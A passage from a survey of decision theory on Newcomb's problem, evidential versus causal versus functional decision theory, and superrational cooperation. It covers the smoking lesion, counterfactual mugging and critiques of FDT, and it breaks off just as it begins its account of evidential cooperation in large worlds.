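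Causal decision theorists explain the gap in winnings differently. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that two-boxers never had a chance to get a million, because the riches "were reserved for the irrational". Wells illustrates this with a problem called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts a million dollars in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes only the opaque box and gets a million, while green-eyed Green takes both boxes and gets a thousand. Blue is far richer, but she leaves a thousand dollars behind each time, and nobody would recommend her choices. On Wells's account, if Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack, one-boxers are rich for the same kind of reason as Blue.

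Bluecomb shows that the better chooser can end up poorer, but it doesn't show that one-boxers choose badly. Blue knows the colour of her eyes, so her choice gives her no evidence about whether the million is there, and an EDT agent in her place would take both boxes. The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know the result of the scan, and her choice is her best evidence of it.

The causal answer also needs some adjustment for the prisoner's dilemma, where nobody hands out rewards for predicted choices. A cooperator among cooperating copies gets $38 because nineteen other people each gave her $2, but she would have had $43 if she had defected. A defector among defecting copies gets $5, and would have had nothing if he had cooperated. So a causal decision theorist can say that the cooperator was lucky that the others cooperated, and that the defector chose the better option given that the others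 defected. An evidential decision theorist will answer that neither player knew whether the others would cooperate, except by working out what they themselves would do.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a rival to both CDT and EDT and deny that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They imagine a rule of always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make this rule look good by rewarding only the people who follow it, but that would be unfair because it would reward a method of deciding. Newcomb's predictor instead gives the million to any agent who predictably takes one box, whatever her reasons. A two-boxer can accept this and still reply that, by the time she chooses, it is too late to become predictable as a one-boxer.

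Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the claim that the two-boxers had no opportunity to get rich. In Harry Frankfurt's well-known examples, somebody stands ready to stop an agent from choosing differently but never has to step in. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees with Frankfurt's followers that such an agent lacks opportunities can't also use this claim to excuse the two-boxers. The argument doesn't apply to a causal decision theorist who rejects that view of Frankfurt's cases.

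Lewis didn't expect his own answer to persuade a one-boxer. He tried to imagine a predictor who leaves a million only for people whose choice is irrational by EDT's standards, and found that no such predictor could exist. Suppose that taking one box has the lower evidential value. The predictor then rewards the people it expects to take one box, which makes taking one box excellent evidence of a million and so gives it the higher evidential value. Supposing that taking both boxes has the lower value leads to the same kind of contradiction. If the two choices are tied, the predictor never leaves a million, and taking both is better by a thousand dollars. An EDT agent making a choice like this therefore can't expect the rational option to be the one that goes with poverty, whereas a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem does expect this. Lewis called the result a standoff.

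In 2008 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a case in which EDT agents predictably do worse than CDT agents. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. If she hears that it will, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she hears that it won't, she would rather lose $1 than $2. An EDT agent therefore bets on the Red Sox either way and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A CDT agent bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

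In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), the fullest recent defence of EDT, Arif Ahmed replied that the comparison should be between people who have the same information when they choose. Among bettors who have just heard that they will win, those who back the Red Sox get $2 and those who back the Yankees get $1. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, objects that this judges a decision theory by whether it agrees with EDT. Schwarz would compare people for whom everything outside their control is the same, including what is in the opaque box, and among them two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers. But he admits that he has no neutral argument for his comparison either, and concludes that arguments from wealth always beg the question.

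That seems right for Newcomb's problem, but the dominance argument also assumes something its opponents deny. Evidential decision theorists reject the assumption that the agent should hold the contents of the box fixed while she compares her options. So neither the one-boxer's greater winnings nor the fact that the box is already full or empty refutes the other side.

### How philosophers divide

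The most recent PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, from 2020, found a similar stalemate in the profession as a whole, but not among the specialists. Alongside the 39% for two boxes and the 31% for one, another 31% of those who answered the question gave some other answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Of the 1,785 philosophers who took part, 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. The forum post *2020 PhilPapers survey results* breaks the answers down by field:

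| Group | Number answering | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Philosophers at departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey | 470 | 28% | 43% |

At the comparable departments, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers only among specialists in aesthetics and in Greek and Roman philosophy, and each of those groups had fewer than twenty members.

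The decision theorists have presumably spent the most time on the arguments, so their view deserves some weight. But only 48 of them were surveyed, and people who find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to enter a field whose standard theory is causal. The post's author, a one-boxer, thinks the decision theorists are "astonishingly wrong". The survey question was also only about Newcomb's problem. If Lewis was right that the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, philosophers should answer the two problems alike, but the survey can't show whether they would.

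### Chewing gum and the gene

Critics of EDT have more success with medical examples, in which following the evidence seems plainly foolish. Oesterheld discusses one that Yudkowsky devised in 2010. A study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. Then a second study finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and gives these death rates:

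| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% | 11% |

The two studies can't both be exactly right, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%. Gum protects people in both columns, apparently because the saliva it produces kills the bacteria that cause abscesses. Chewers die more often only because the gene makes people both fond of gum and prone to abscesses.

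A CDT agent chews the gum. Chewing lowers her risk of death by 10 percentage points if she has the gene and by 3 if she doesn't, so if her probability of having the gene is g, it lowers her risk by 3 + 7g points on average. A naive EDT agent compares the death rates of chewers and non-chewers. Suppose that 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers carry the gene. Then about 85% of chewers die of an abscess (0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8%), against about 15% of non-chewers (0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11%). The EDT agent therefore refuses the gum, although it would lower her risk whether or not she has the gene.

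The correlation doesn't have to be strong to produce this result. If she would put her chance of having the gene at 50% after refusing to chew, her risk of death from refusing is 55%. Chewing looks worse to her if it would raise her chance of having the gene above 58%.

Similar examples go back to the start of the debate. Gibbard and Harper used one in 1978, and in 1980 Brian Skyrms described the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher had seriously suggested in the 1950s that smoking and cancer might share a genetic cause. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000, the same amounts as in Newcomb's problem. Some causal decision theorists argue that refusing a thousand dollars because taking it is a sign that the other box is empty is just as irrational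 as giving up a pleasure because it is a sign of a lesion.

### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells answered that a sophisticated EDT agent would chew the gum. A gene can't influence a deliberate choice except through the agent's beliefs and desires. In this case it presumably gives her a craving, or a "tickle", and she can notice the craving before she decides. Once she has noticed it, what she goes on to do tells her nothing further about the gene:

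P(gene | craving and chews) = P(gene | craving and refuses).

The craving screens off her choice from the gene, so she now uses the same probability g of having the gene whichever option she considers. The evidential and causal calculations then both show that chewing lowers her risk by 3 + 7g points. The same is true if she notices that she has no craving, except that g is lower.

A related argument, which Oesterheld credits Ahmed with discussing at length, is that the study's statistics hardly apply to someone who has read it and refuses gum because of an EDT calculation. The people in the study presumably didn't know that gum prevents abscesses. They chewed because they felt like it, which is why their chewing was a sign of the gene. Her reason for refusing played no part in their behaviour, so her refusal is hardly evidence that she lacks the gene, just as wet grass is hardly evidence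 of rain to someone who knows that the sprinkler has been on. Without that evidence, she has no reason to refuse.

In another post, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz reports that Ahmed rejects most of the supposedly realistic Newcomb problems discussed in his book. Ahmed accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where neither cooperation nor defection is obviously wrong. If Ahmed is right, causal decision theorists have no everyday example in which EDT leads to a clear mistake. Schwarz thinks Newcomb's original problem is less far-fetched than this suggests, because an agent faces it as soon as she believes someone has predicted her choice.

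The defence depends on how well the agent knows her own mind. A gene might work without any craving she could notice, for instance by affecting how convincing she finds certain arguments, including the argument for chewing. Then she would learn about the gene only by reaching a conclusion, and nothing she knew beforehand would screen that conclusion off. Simon Huttegger has tried to repair the defence by supposing that the agent learns more about her own inclinations as she deliberates, but critics reply that his version still needs questionable assumptions to make EDT and CDT agree.

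Some evidentialists reject the defence. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a forum post, argues that the defence doesn't apply to the standard medical cases and that evidential reasoning gives good results in them anyway. On this view, an agent who can't screen off her choice should do whatever indicates good health. The view is consistent, but it is hard to accept in the gum case, where chewing helps her either way.

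The defence has a drawback even where it works. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent who uses it to justify smoking will also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The same reasoning can lead to defection in a prisoner's dilemma. In Nozick's case of the brothers with a shared gene, for example, a brother who can feel which way he is inclined may have no evidential reason left to cooperate.

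The tickle defence has much less effect when a player faces an exact copy of herself, because even if she knows all her feelings, she can't know what they will both do until she decides. An EDT agent can therefore consistently chew gum and cooperate with a copy. But she will cooperate with far fewer people than she would if she considered only how often their choices match hers, because much of human similarity is similarity of temperament, which people can often feel in themselves.

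### Shared causes and shared reasoning

Oesterheld also gives a separate reply to the medical examples. The gene is correlated with chewing gum because it causes people to chew it, whereas two players who use the same method of reasoning make the same choice because the method has only one answer. If these correlations are different in kind, an agent could ignore the medical kind and still take the other into account. Several theories are designed to do this, including a variant of CDT by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. An agent who follows one of them chews gum, takes one box and cooperates with similar players.

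Yudkowsky and Soares use a test to argue that even a causal decision theorist recognizes a difference between a predictor and a lesion. They imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box, which takes effect before the prediction, and one to give up smoking, which takes effect before any cancer has spread. She will accept the first, because it will cause the predictor to expect one-boxing and fill the box, but reject the second, because it has no effect on the lesion.

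Causal decision theorists can accept this result without changing their minds, because they agree that an agent benefits from becoming a one-boxer before the predictor makes its prediction. They deny that the agent benefits from taking one box afterwards, when it can no longer affect the prediction, and the test provides no evidence on that question.

Some cases are also hard to place on either side of the line. If the property that Wells's predictor scans for is present from birth, a commitment to take one box wouldn't change the scan. By this test the predictor is then like the lesion, although the boxes, the money and the rate of correct predictions may be the same as before. Two people with the same upbringing or training are harder still to classify. Their choices may match partly because their upbringing gave them similar feelings and partly because it taught them to reason alike, and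 neither person can easily tell how much is due to each.

In any case, an orthodox evidential decision theorist can't use this reply. The EDT formula contains only conditional probabilities, and a probability is the same number whether the correlation comes from a gene or from shared reasoning. A philosopher can use the distinction between these two sources to defend superrational cooperation, but not to defend EDT.

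### When the agent already knows what the others will do

Oesterheld's postal worker, with his almost perfect forecasts, shows that screening off can destroy cooperation as well as save an agent from refusing useful medicine. For a player who has heard the forecast,

E(other cooperators | I cooperate, forecast) ≈ E(other cooperators | I defect, forecast),

where E is the number she expects. Cooperating costs $5 and each extra cooperator is worth $2 to her, so the two sides would have to differ by more than 2.5 people for EDT to favour cooperation.

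A little doubt about the forecast isn't enough to restore that difference. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the postal worker made the forecast up, in which case all nineteen others would choose as she does. If her choice doesn't alter that 5%, it makes an expected difference of 0.05 × 19, or slightly less than one person. She would need to think there was more than a 13% chance that the forecast was worthless.

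The writer Paul Almond said of cases like this that lack of knowledge is power. Oesterheld prefers to call it evidential power. The player's choice is informative only while she is ignorant, so she has a reason to stay ignorant. If the others are perfect copies who will do as she does, and the postal worker visits everyone, she expects $38 if nobody listens to him and $5 if everybody does. As an EDT agent, she should be willing to pay up to $33 to avoid hearing him.

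Wells describes the same behaviour in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent must either look inside the opaque box before choosing or pay a fee not to. Once an EDT agent has looked, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because her choice no longer gives her evidence about what is in the opaque one. She can foresee this, so with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, she expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 minus the fee if she doesn't. She will therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. A CDT agent will look rather than pay, since she takes both boxes either way.

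The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that it is always rational to gather relevant evidence before making a decision if the evidence is free. An EDT agent breaks this rule. Schwarz puts the argument from the well-informed friend in similar terms in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, saying that the agent knows some information would make her prefer both boxes. An evidential decision theorist can reply that learning what is in the box changes what the choice is evidence of, so the preference she would have afterwards needn't guide her now. She can also point out that she does well by not looking. Wells grants that, even after paying the fee, EDT agents end up richer on average than CDT agents in this problem.

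Wells then constructs another problem in which they end up poorer, and in which nobody can complain of unequal opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box free or, absurdly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has guessed which she will do and has set a light accordingly:

| | Predictor expects her to take it free | Predictor expects her to buy |
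|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | Light on or off, by coin toss |
| Invoice in the box | Light on or off, by coin toss | Light off |

She may look at the light before she decides, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

Suppose the predictor is always right and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If she buys, the predictor expected it, and the light can then be on only if the box contains the cheque, so she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box free, the chance of a cheque is two thirds and she expects $2,667, so she buys. If the light is off, she expects to lose $3,667 by buying and $4,000 by taking the box free, so again she buys.

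But before she looks, she can work out that buying every time would lose her $2,000 on average, because half of all boxes contain the invoice whatever she does. So she pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box free without looking, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent ignores the light, takes the box free, and gains $1,000 on average.

This is a better argument against EDT than the wealth argument was against CDT. A coin toss determines what is in the boxes, so EDT agents get as many cheques as CDT agents. Ahmed's reply to Arntzenius also seems to help little here, because everyone has the same information when they decide whether to pay the fee. An EDT agent can still blame her inability to bind herself. If she could look at the light and keep to her plan of taking the box free, she would do as well as anyone. But a CDT agent has a similar excuse in Newcomb's problem, where, before the prediction,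 she would gladly have bound herself to take one box. Advocates of updateless choice, which means acting on the policy one would have picked before receiving one's present information, think that both agents should act as though they had made the commitment.

Screening off is probably the most important limit on evidential cooperation in ordinary dealings between people. People can usually learn about one another from past behaviour, reputation and conversation, which are all better guides than introspection. Oesterheld accepts this, and thinks superrationality rarely makes much difference on Earth. His own argument concerns distant agents we know almost nothing about, who are so numerous that very weak correlations with each might add up.

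### Making an exception of oneself

If a player's decision is evidence about what the others will do, it may seem that she could benefit by choosing a policy that favors her. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who adopts the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". If all twenty players followed it, Dennis would get $43 and everyone else $36. Dennis might argue that similar reasoners reach the same conclusion, so his adopting this policy is evidence that the others have adopted it too.

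Dennis misjudges what his decision is evidence of. He favours the policy because he is Dennis and wants the money. Another player, Dana, has no interest in making Dennis rich, so his reasons wouldn't lead her to adopt his policy. If she reasons as he does, she will arrive at "cooperate, unless your name is Dana". Dennis should therefore take his decision as a sign that each of the others is also making an exception for herself, in which case all twenty defect and get $5 each.

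Oesterheld concludes that, in general, doing something for a particular reason gives an agent no evidence about people who don't have that reason or don't care about it. People apply this rule all the time without noticing. Someone who sees Anna bandage her wounded right arm expects Bob, who has hurt his left arm, to bandage his left arm rather than his right arm or Anna's, because the observer understands that Anna was trying to stop the bleeding where she was hurt.

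The rule also limits superrationality. If a player cooperates because she finds Hofstadter's argument convincing, her choice is evidence only about people who might find it convincing too. Oesterheld gives the example of a donation game against nineteen people who make fun of superrationality at every opportunity. Even if they resemble her in other respects, she learns nothing about their choices by cooperating on superrational grounds, so under EDT she should defect.

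This answers Dennis, but a player might have a less arbitrary reason to treat herself as an exception. Suppose she notices an argument for defecting that she thinks most of the others have missed. Her decision is then evidence only about the others who have noticed it. If there are two of them, her cooperation indicates at most two extra cooperators, worth $4, so she should keep her $5. If there are three, cooperating may be worth it. She therefore needs to know how unusual her thinking is, which people tend to overestimate. If she believes that nobody else has noticed the argument, each of the other nineteen players may believe the same about themselves.

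The rule depends on whether two people share a reason, and there is no agreed method for deciding when they do. Dennis's reason for defecting can be described as "I want the money for Dennis" or as "I want the money for myself", and he shares it with Dana only under the second description. Oesterheld compares this to the difficulty in Kant's ethics of saying which maxim, or general principle, a person is acting on. He thinks the question about correlation, unlike Kant's, has a correct answer, which would follow from a full theory of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains the agent itself. Nobody had such a theory when he wrote, so players had to rely on their everyday sense of who thinks as they do.

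## Choosing a policy instead of a single act, from 2006

Since 2006, researchers working mostly outside philosophy departments have tried to build shared reasoning into the decision rule. Under their theories, an agent compares what would happen if her decision procedure gave each possible answer everywhere it is used. In several of these theories, she also judges her options as she would have before learning what situation she is in.

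### From Drescher to functional decision theory

The computer scientist Gary Drescher set out an early general theory in *Good and Real* (2006), a book about how choice and ethics fit into a mechanical, deterministic universe. In such a universe, an agent's choice results from a computation that could only have come out one way. Drescher argued that the agent can still sensibly ask what would be true if she chose otherwise. In his view, an act can be a means to something it doesn't cause, as long as it would be true if she performed the act. He used this idea to defend taking one box, cooperating with similar agents, and even helping people who can't help in return.

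Yudkowsky and Soares credit Drescher with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts a million dollars in the second box if and only if she expects the agent to leave the thousand dollars in the first box on seeing both full. CDT and EDT agents who see both boxes full take both, as they would in the original problem if they had looked into the opaque box. Drescher's agent leaves the thousand, and only agents who do so usually find a million in the second box.

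The programmer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in a 2009 forum post, and Yudkowsky described the related timeless decision theory in 2010. A timeless agent first revises her probabilities to fit what she has observed. She then chooses as though she were setting the output of an abstract computation, which her twin or a good predictor may also be carrying out. An updateless agent skips this revision and, in the theory's usual form, chooses a whole policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017 as a general statement of this approach, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented it in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

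### What functional decision theory computes

A decision function takes what an agent knows as its input and gives an act as its output. Write x for what she has observed, A for her act, F for her decision function and V for the value of the outcome. In slightly simplified notation, she chooses the a that maximizes:

- under EDT, E(V | x, A = a)
- under CDT, E(V | x, do(A = a))
- under FDT, E(V | do(F(x) = a))

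An FDT agent imagines changing the output of her decision function and everything that depends on that output, rather than only her own act. She uses her observation x to identify which output she is choosing, but not to rule out the possibilities in which she would have observed something else.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the twins get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both twins compute the same function F, so setting its output to "cooperate" makes both cooperate and earns the agent $1,000,000. Setting it to "defect" earns her $1,000, so an FDT agent cooperates. An EDT agent calculates the same two payoffs, but by treating her act as evidence about her twin's.

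Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the function and the twins' acts subjunctive dependence, and illustrate it with calculators. Two working calculators will give the same answer to the same sum, even if aliens built one on the far side of the universe. But if both happen to be pink, painting one green would leave the other pink. An FDT agent takes account of shared computation and ignores coincidence. She also ignores the smoking lesion, so she smokes without needing the tickle defence.

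FDT and EDT can therefore disagree about ordinary partners. Suppose a player thinks her partner's choice has an 80% chance of matching hers, which is an evidential gap of 0.6 (80% minus 20%). Two thirds of the gap comes from a shared temperament that she can't detect in herself, and one third from a shared way of reasoning. If she follows EDT, she cooperates when her partner would gain more than 1.67 times what she gives up. FDT counts only the 0.2 that comes from shared reasoning, so under FDT her partner would have to gain more than five times what she gives up.

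### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, who contributed to the same forum as Dai, devised a harsher test called counterfactual mugging in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent knows all this, including that the coin has landed tails.

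CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay, because paying now costs $100 and brings nothing. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying was worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays, and so does an FDT agent, although both know that they will never see the $10,000.

The predictor doesn't have to be very good. If it is right with probability p, then before the coin is tossed, a policy of paying has an expected value of 5,000p − 50 dollars and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 5,000(1 − p) dollars, so paying is better when p exceeds 0.505. This is Lewis's threshold of (1 + r)/2 again, with r equal to 100/10,000. The problem is in effect a donation game between two versions of one agent, in which the version who sees tails gives up $100 for the version who would have seen heads. The version who sees tails has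 a reason to pay only if she should care about money she would have received if the coin had landed heads, even though she knows it didn't.

An updateless agent can still act on evidence. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but, after tasting both kinds, prefers hummus. He objects that going by her earlier probabilities would require her to choose avocado. Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher, replied in the comments that the best plan by those probabilities is to take whichever sandwich she turns out to like. The coin case differs because the predictor rewards the agent on heads for what it would do on tails.

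### When the agent has seen what others do

The same reasoning applies to an agent who already knows another player's move. Suppose two copies play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A coin toss decides who moves first, and the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. If the first cooperates, the second can get 5 by defecting or 3 by cooperating. Her choice is no longer evidence about the first player's, so a CDT or EDT agent would defect. A first mover who foresees this also defects, and both get 1.

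Before the toss, a copy can compare plans that cover both roles. If both copies follow the same plan, cooperating in both roles gives each of them 3, cooperating in one role and defecting in the other gives an average of 2.5, and defecting in both gives 1. An updateless second mover therefore cooperates after seeing the first mover cooperate. But if the temptation payoff were 10, the copies would average 5 by having the first mover cooperate and the second defect, so an updateless second mover would defect.

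In Oesterheld's donation game, a player can reason the same way after hearing from the postal worker that all nineteen others will cooperate. If the players are copies, each gets $38 under a policy of cooperating after such news, but only $5 under a policy of keeping the $5. They therefore have no need to pay the postal worker to stay away.

Bad news is harder to deal with. If he says that eighteen of the others will defect, they may not reason as she does, and cooperating would waste her $5. Or they may reason as she does, and his forecast is correct only because they all defect when they hear it. An updateless player has to ask which of these explanations was more likely before he arrived.

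### Binding oneself before being copied

A CDT agent can also end up following a policy if she can bind herself early enough. Suppose she is about to be copied, the two resulting agents will play the dilemma in separate rooms, and she cares how both do. If she does nothing, both will be CDT agents, so they will defect and get 1 each. If she first binds herself to cooperate with her copy, both will inherit the commitment and get 3 each. The commitment causes the copy to cooperate, so she has an ordinary causal reason to make it.

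After the copying, she no longer has that reason. She can't change an existing copy by binding herself, and she would get less by cooperating whatever the copy did. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, in general, a CDT agent would modify itself to stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in those already under way. A program that bound itself on Tuesday would cooperate with copies made on Wednesday but defect against copies made on Monday, even if the Monday copies reasoned exactly as it had. It would also have no causal reason to bind itself to cooperate with a stranger who had independently come to reason the same way.

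Some causal decision theorists accept this inconsistency over time as rational. MacAskill prefers to apply CDT to people's characters as well as their acts. Others can often tell what sort of person someone is, so he thinks it can be best to be a cooperative person even when defecting is the right act. This explains a good deal of cooperation between people who meet. But becoming a cooperator only influences those who can respond to the change, so it gives no reason to cooperate with a twin whom the change cannot affect.

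### Armstrong's agents with a common goal

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, takes the reasoning a person would use before being copied and tries to extend it to agents who never had a common ancestor. He considers a machine that tosses a fair coin and creates one agent on heads, or two identical agents in separate rooms on tails. Each agent may pay £x for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin fell tails. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent should put the probability of tails at 1/2 or 2/3. Armstrong avoids that dispute by asking which policy would best serve the agents' goals.

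If the agents are all raising money for the same cause, a policy of buying the coupon brings in an average of

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so they should buy at any price below £2/3. If they care about the average gain per agent instead, buying is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, and they should pay no more than 50 pence. The right price therefore depends on how the agents value one another's gains, even though they all agree about the coin.

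Someone about to be copied could bind her successors to the best policy, but the machine's agents have no such predecessor. Armstrong answers that identical agents who face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should decide the same way however they came to exist. He thinks an agent who had forgotten her past shouldn't pay to remember it before choosing. A causal decision theorist could reply that it matters whether she once made a commitment.

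For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong introduces linkings. A linking restricts which combinations of decisions two agents can reach, and it is self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, because two players who believe it will both cooperate. An example of a linking that isn't self-confirming is "we will choose differently", because two players who believe it will both defect, each hoping to get 5. Under anthropic decision theory, an agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, and then chooses what is best given that linking.

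Armstrong leaves the theory incomplete because agents who differ may disagree about how to divide what they gain by cooperating. Identical agents don't have this problem, since neither can expect to gain at the other's expense if both use the same strategy. Two different agents might each prefer an arrangement that favours them, like the couple choosing between boxing and ballet, and they would have to settle on one without talking. Armstrong says they need a fair, or at least agreed, way to divide the gains, but he doesn't supply one.

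### Are the recommendations acceptable?

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which then rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he explains why he finds the advice of functional decision theory (FDT) "insane". Suppose a victim can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows that nobody will ever blackmail him again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz objects that this victim has already received one, and no choice he makes now can change that.

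MacAskill's example, Bomb, has even higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion left a note explaining that the predictor put the bomb there after predicting that the agent would take the right box. Under FDT, the agent should take the left box, since agents who would do so almost always find no bomb there. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

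Demski compared the agent to a gambler who accepts excellent odds and loses. Judged in advance, the policy of taking the left box saves $100 at a 10⁻²⁴ risk of a terrible death, which is a good bet for anyone who would pay less than $10²⁶ to avoid that death. The comparison is inexact because a gambler who has lost can't take back her stake, while the agent can still take the right box. She should burn only if she is already bound to her policy or ought to act as though she were, and the two sides disagree about whether either is true.

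Some commenters replied that Guaranteed Payoffs also gives the wrong answer in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers him a ride to the city for $1,000, to be paid on arrival. She is very good at detecting lies, so she leaves behind anyone who wouldn't pay. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the transparent Newcomb problem in a different setting, and suspect that people find paying more reasonable here partly because refusing would betray someone who saved the traveller's life.

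Another commenter thought the answer in Bomb might depend on what the agent values. If the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. An agent following updateless decision theory ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me", so she effectively cares about both the simulation and the real person. Someone who cared only about herself could reasonably take the right box, because her choice would matter to her only if she were real.

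Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that FDT agents get more of what they want. Schwarz objects that this depends on which agents one compares. Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay do better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how rarely they receive threats, and he thinks they can do worse even by that standard. Schwarz imagines a man who would be miserable as a parent but has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist and be miserable, so FDT recommends having children. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and is happier.

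Schwarz would rather build CDT agents who care about others. If a player values the other's payoff as much as her own, cooperation dominates in the dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating makes the total payoff 6 rather than 5 if the other cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects. Such a player needs no theory of correlation. She also cooperates with partners quite unlike her, including those who take advantage of her, whereas a selfish FDT agent would defect against them.

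### Is there a fact about who runs the same procedure?

MacAskill's deepest objection concerns what counts as running the same procedure. He imagines two calculators that differ only in that the second shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the second calculator works out the sum and then gives the negative of the answer, so the two run different algorithms. But if people in the country the second calculator comes from use the sign for positive numbers, the two run the same algorithm. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machines themselves settles whether the algorithms are the same. Whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's procedure would then depend on how someone chose to interpret it, and so would the agent's correct choice under FDT.

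If two processes counted as the same whenever some interpretation made them match, far too many would count as the same. MacAskill supposes that some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's procedure. The agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her decision.

One commenter answered that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed rule translates every output of one into an output of the other. A simulation that prints "deux boîtes" is equivalent to an agent who says "two boxes", because the predictor responds to that output by leaving the second box empty. This is a good answer for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's behaviour shows which translation matters. It is less helpful for two separate agents, because nobody reads one's output as a prediction of the other's.

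Demski replied that anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs facts about which computations a physical process carries out, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering. He agreed that a satisfactory account would have to exclude cases like the US economy, and he didn't claim to have one. His reply also doesn't work against philosophers who reject the computational view of mind.

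Partial similarity is another problem for FDT. MacAskill describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. The predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's decision procedure, so an FDT agent apparently takes both boxes, even though one-boxing was supposed to be one of the theory's attractions. Demski was willing to accept this, but thought that a weaker connection might remain. If, for example, a tenth of Scots had read a certain fairy tale as children, and it affected how they think about such problems, a Scot who had read it could suppose that the other readers would have chosen differently if she had.

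Even if an agent knew exactly who shared her procedure, she would have to imagine it giving an answer that it doesn't give. A mathematical function has only one output for each input, so she would be supposing a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including that the second box is both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, but they accept that the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning is FDT's main drawback. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, which involves no contradiction.

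These problems are least serious for two instances of one program that receive the same input, since the instances match under any sensible interpretation, and much worse for two people or two separately written programs. An EDT agent can avoid the problems because she needs only a probability that the other agent will choose as she does, not a judgment about whether they share a procedure. But without an account of shared procedures, she can't explain why a common way of reasoning should count for more than a common gene.

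## Cooperation with distant agents who hold other values, from 2017

Oesterheld's 2017 argument rests on the point that even a very small evidential gap can matter if enough agents are involved. The universe probably contains far more agents than people on Earth could ever reach, and some of them may reason much as people here do but want different things. If someone promotes those agents' values, she gets evidence that similar agents elsewhere are promoting her own. Oesterheld called benefiting the values of distant, causally unreachable agents for this reason multiverse-wide superrationality. It is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

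### The argument

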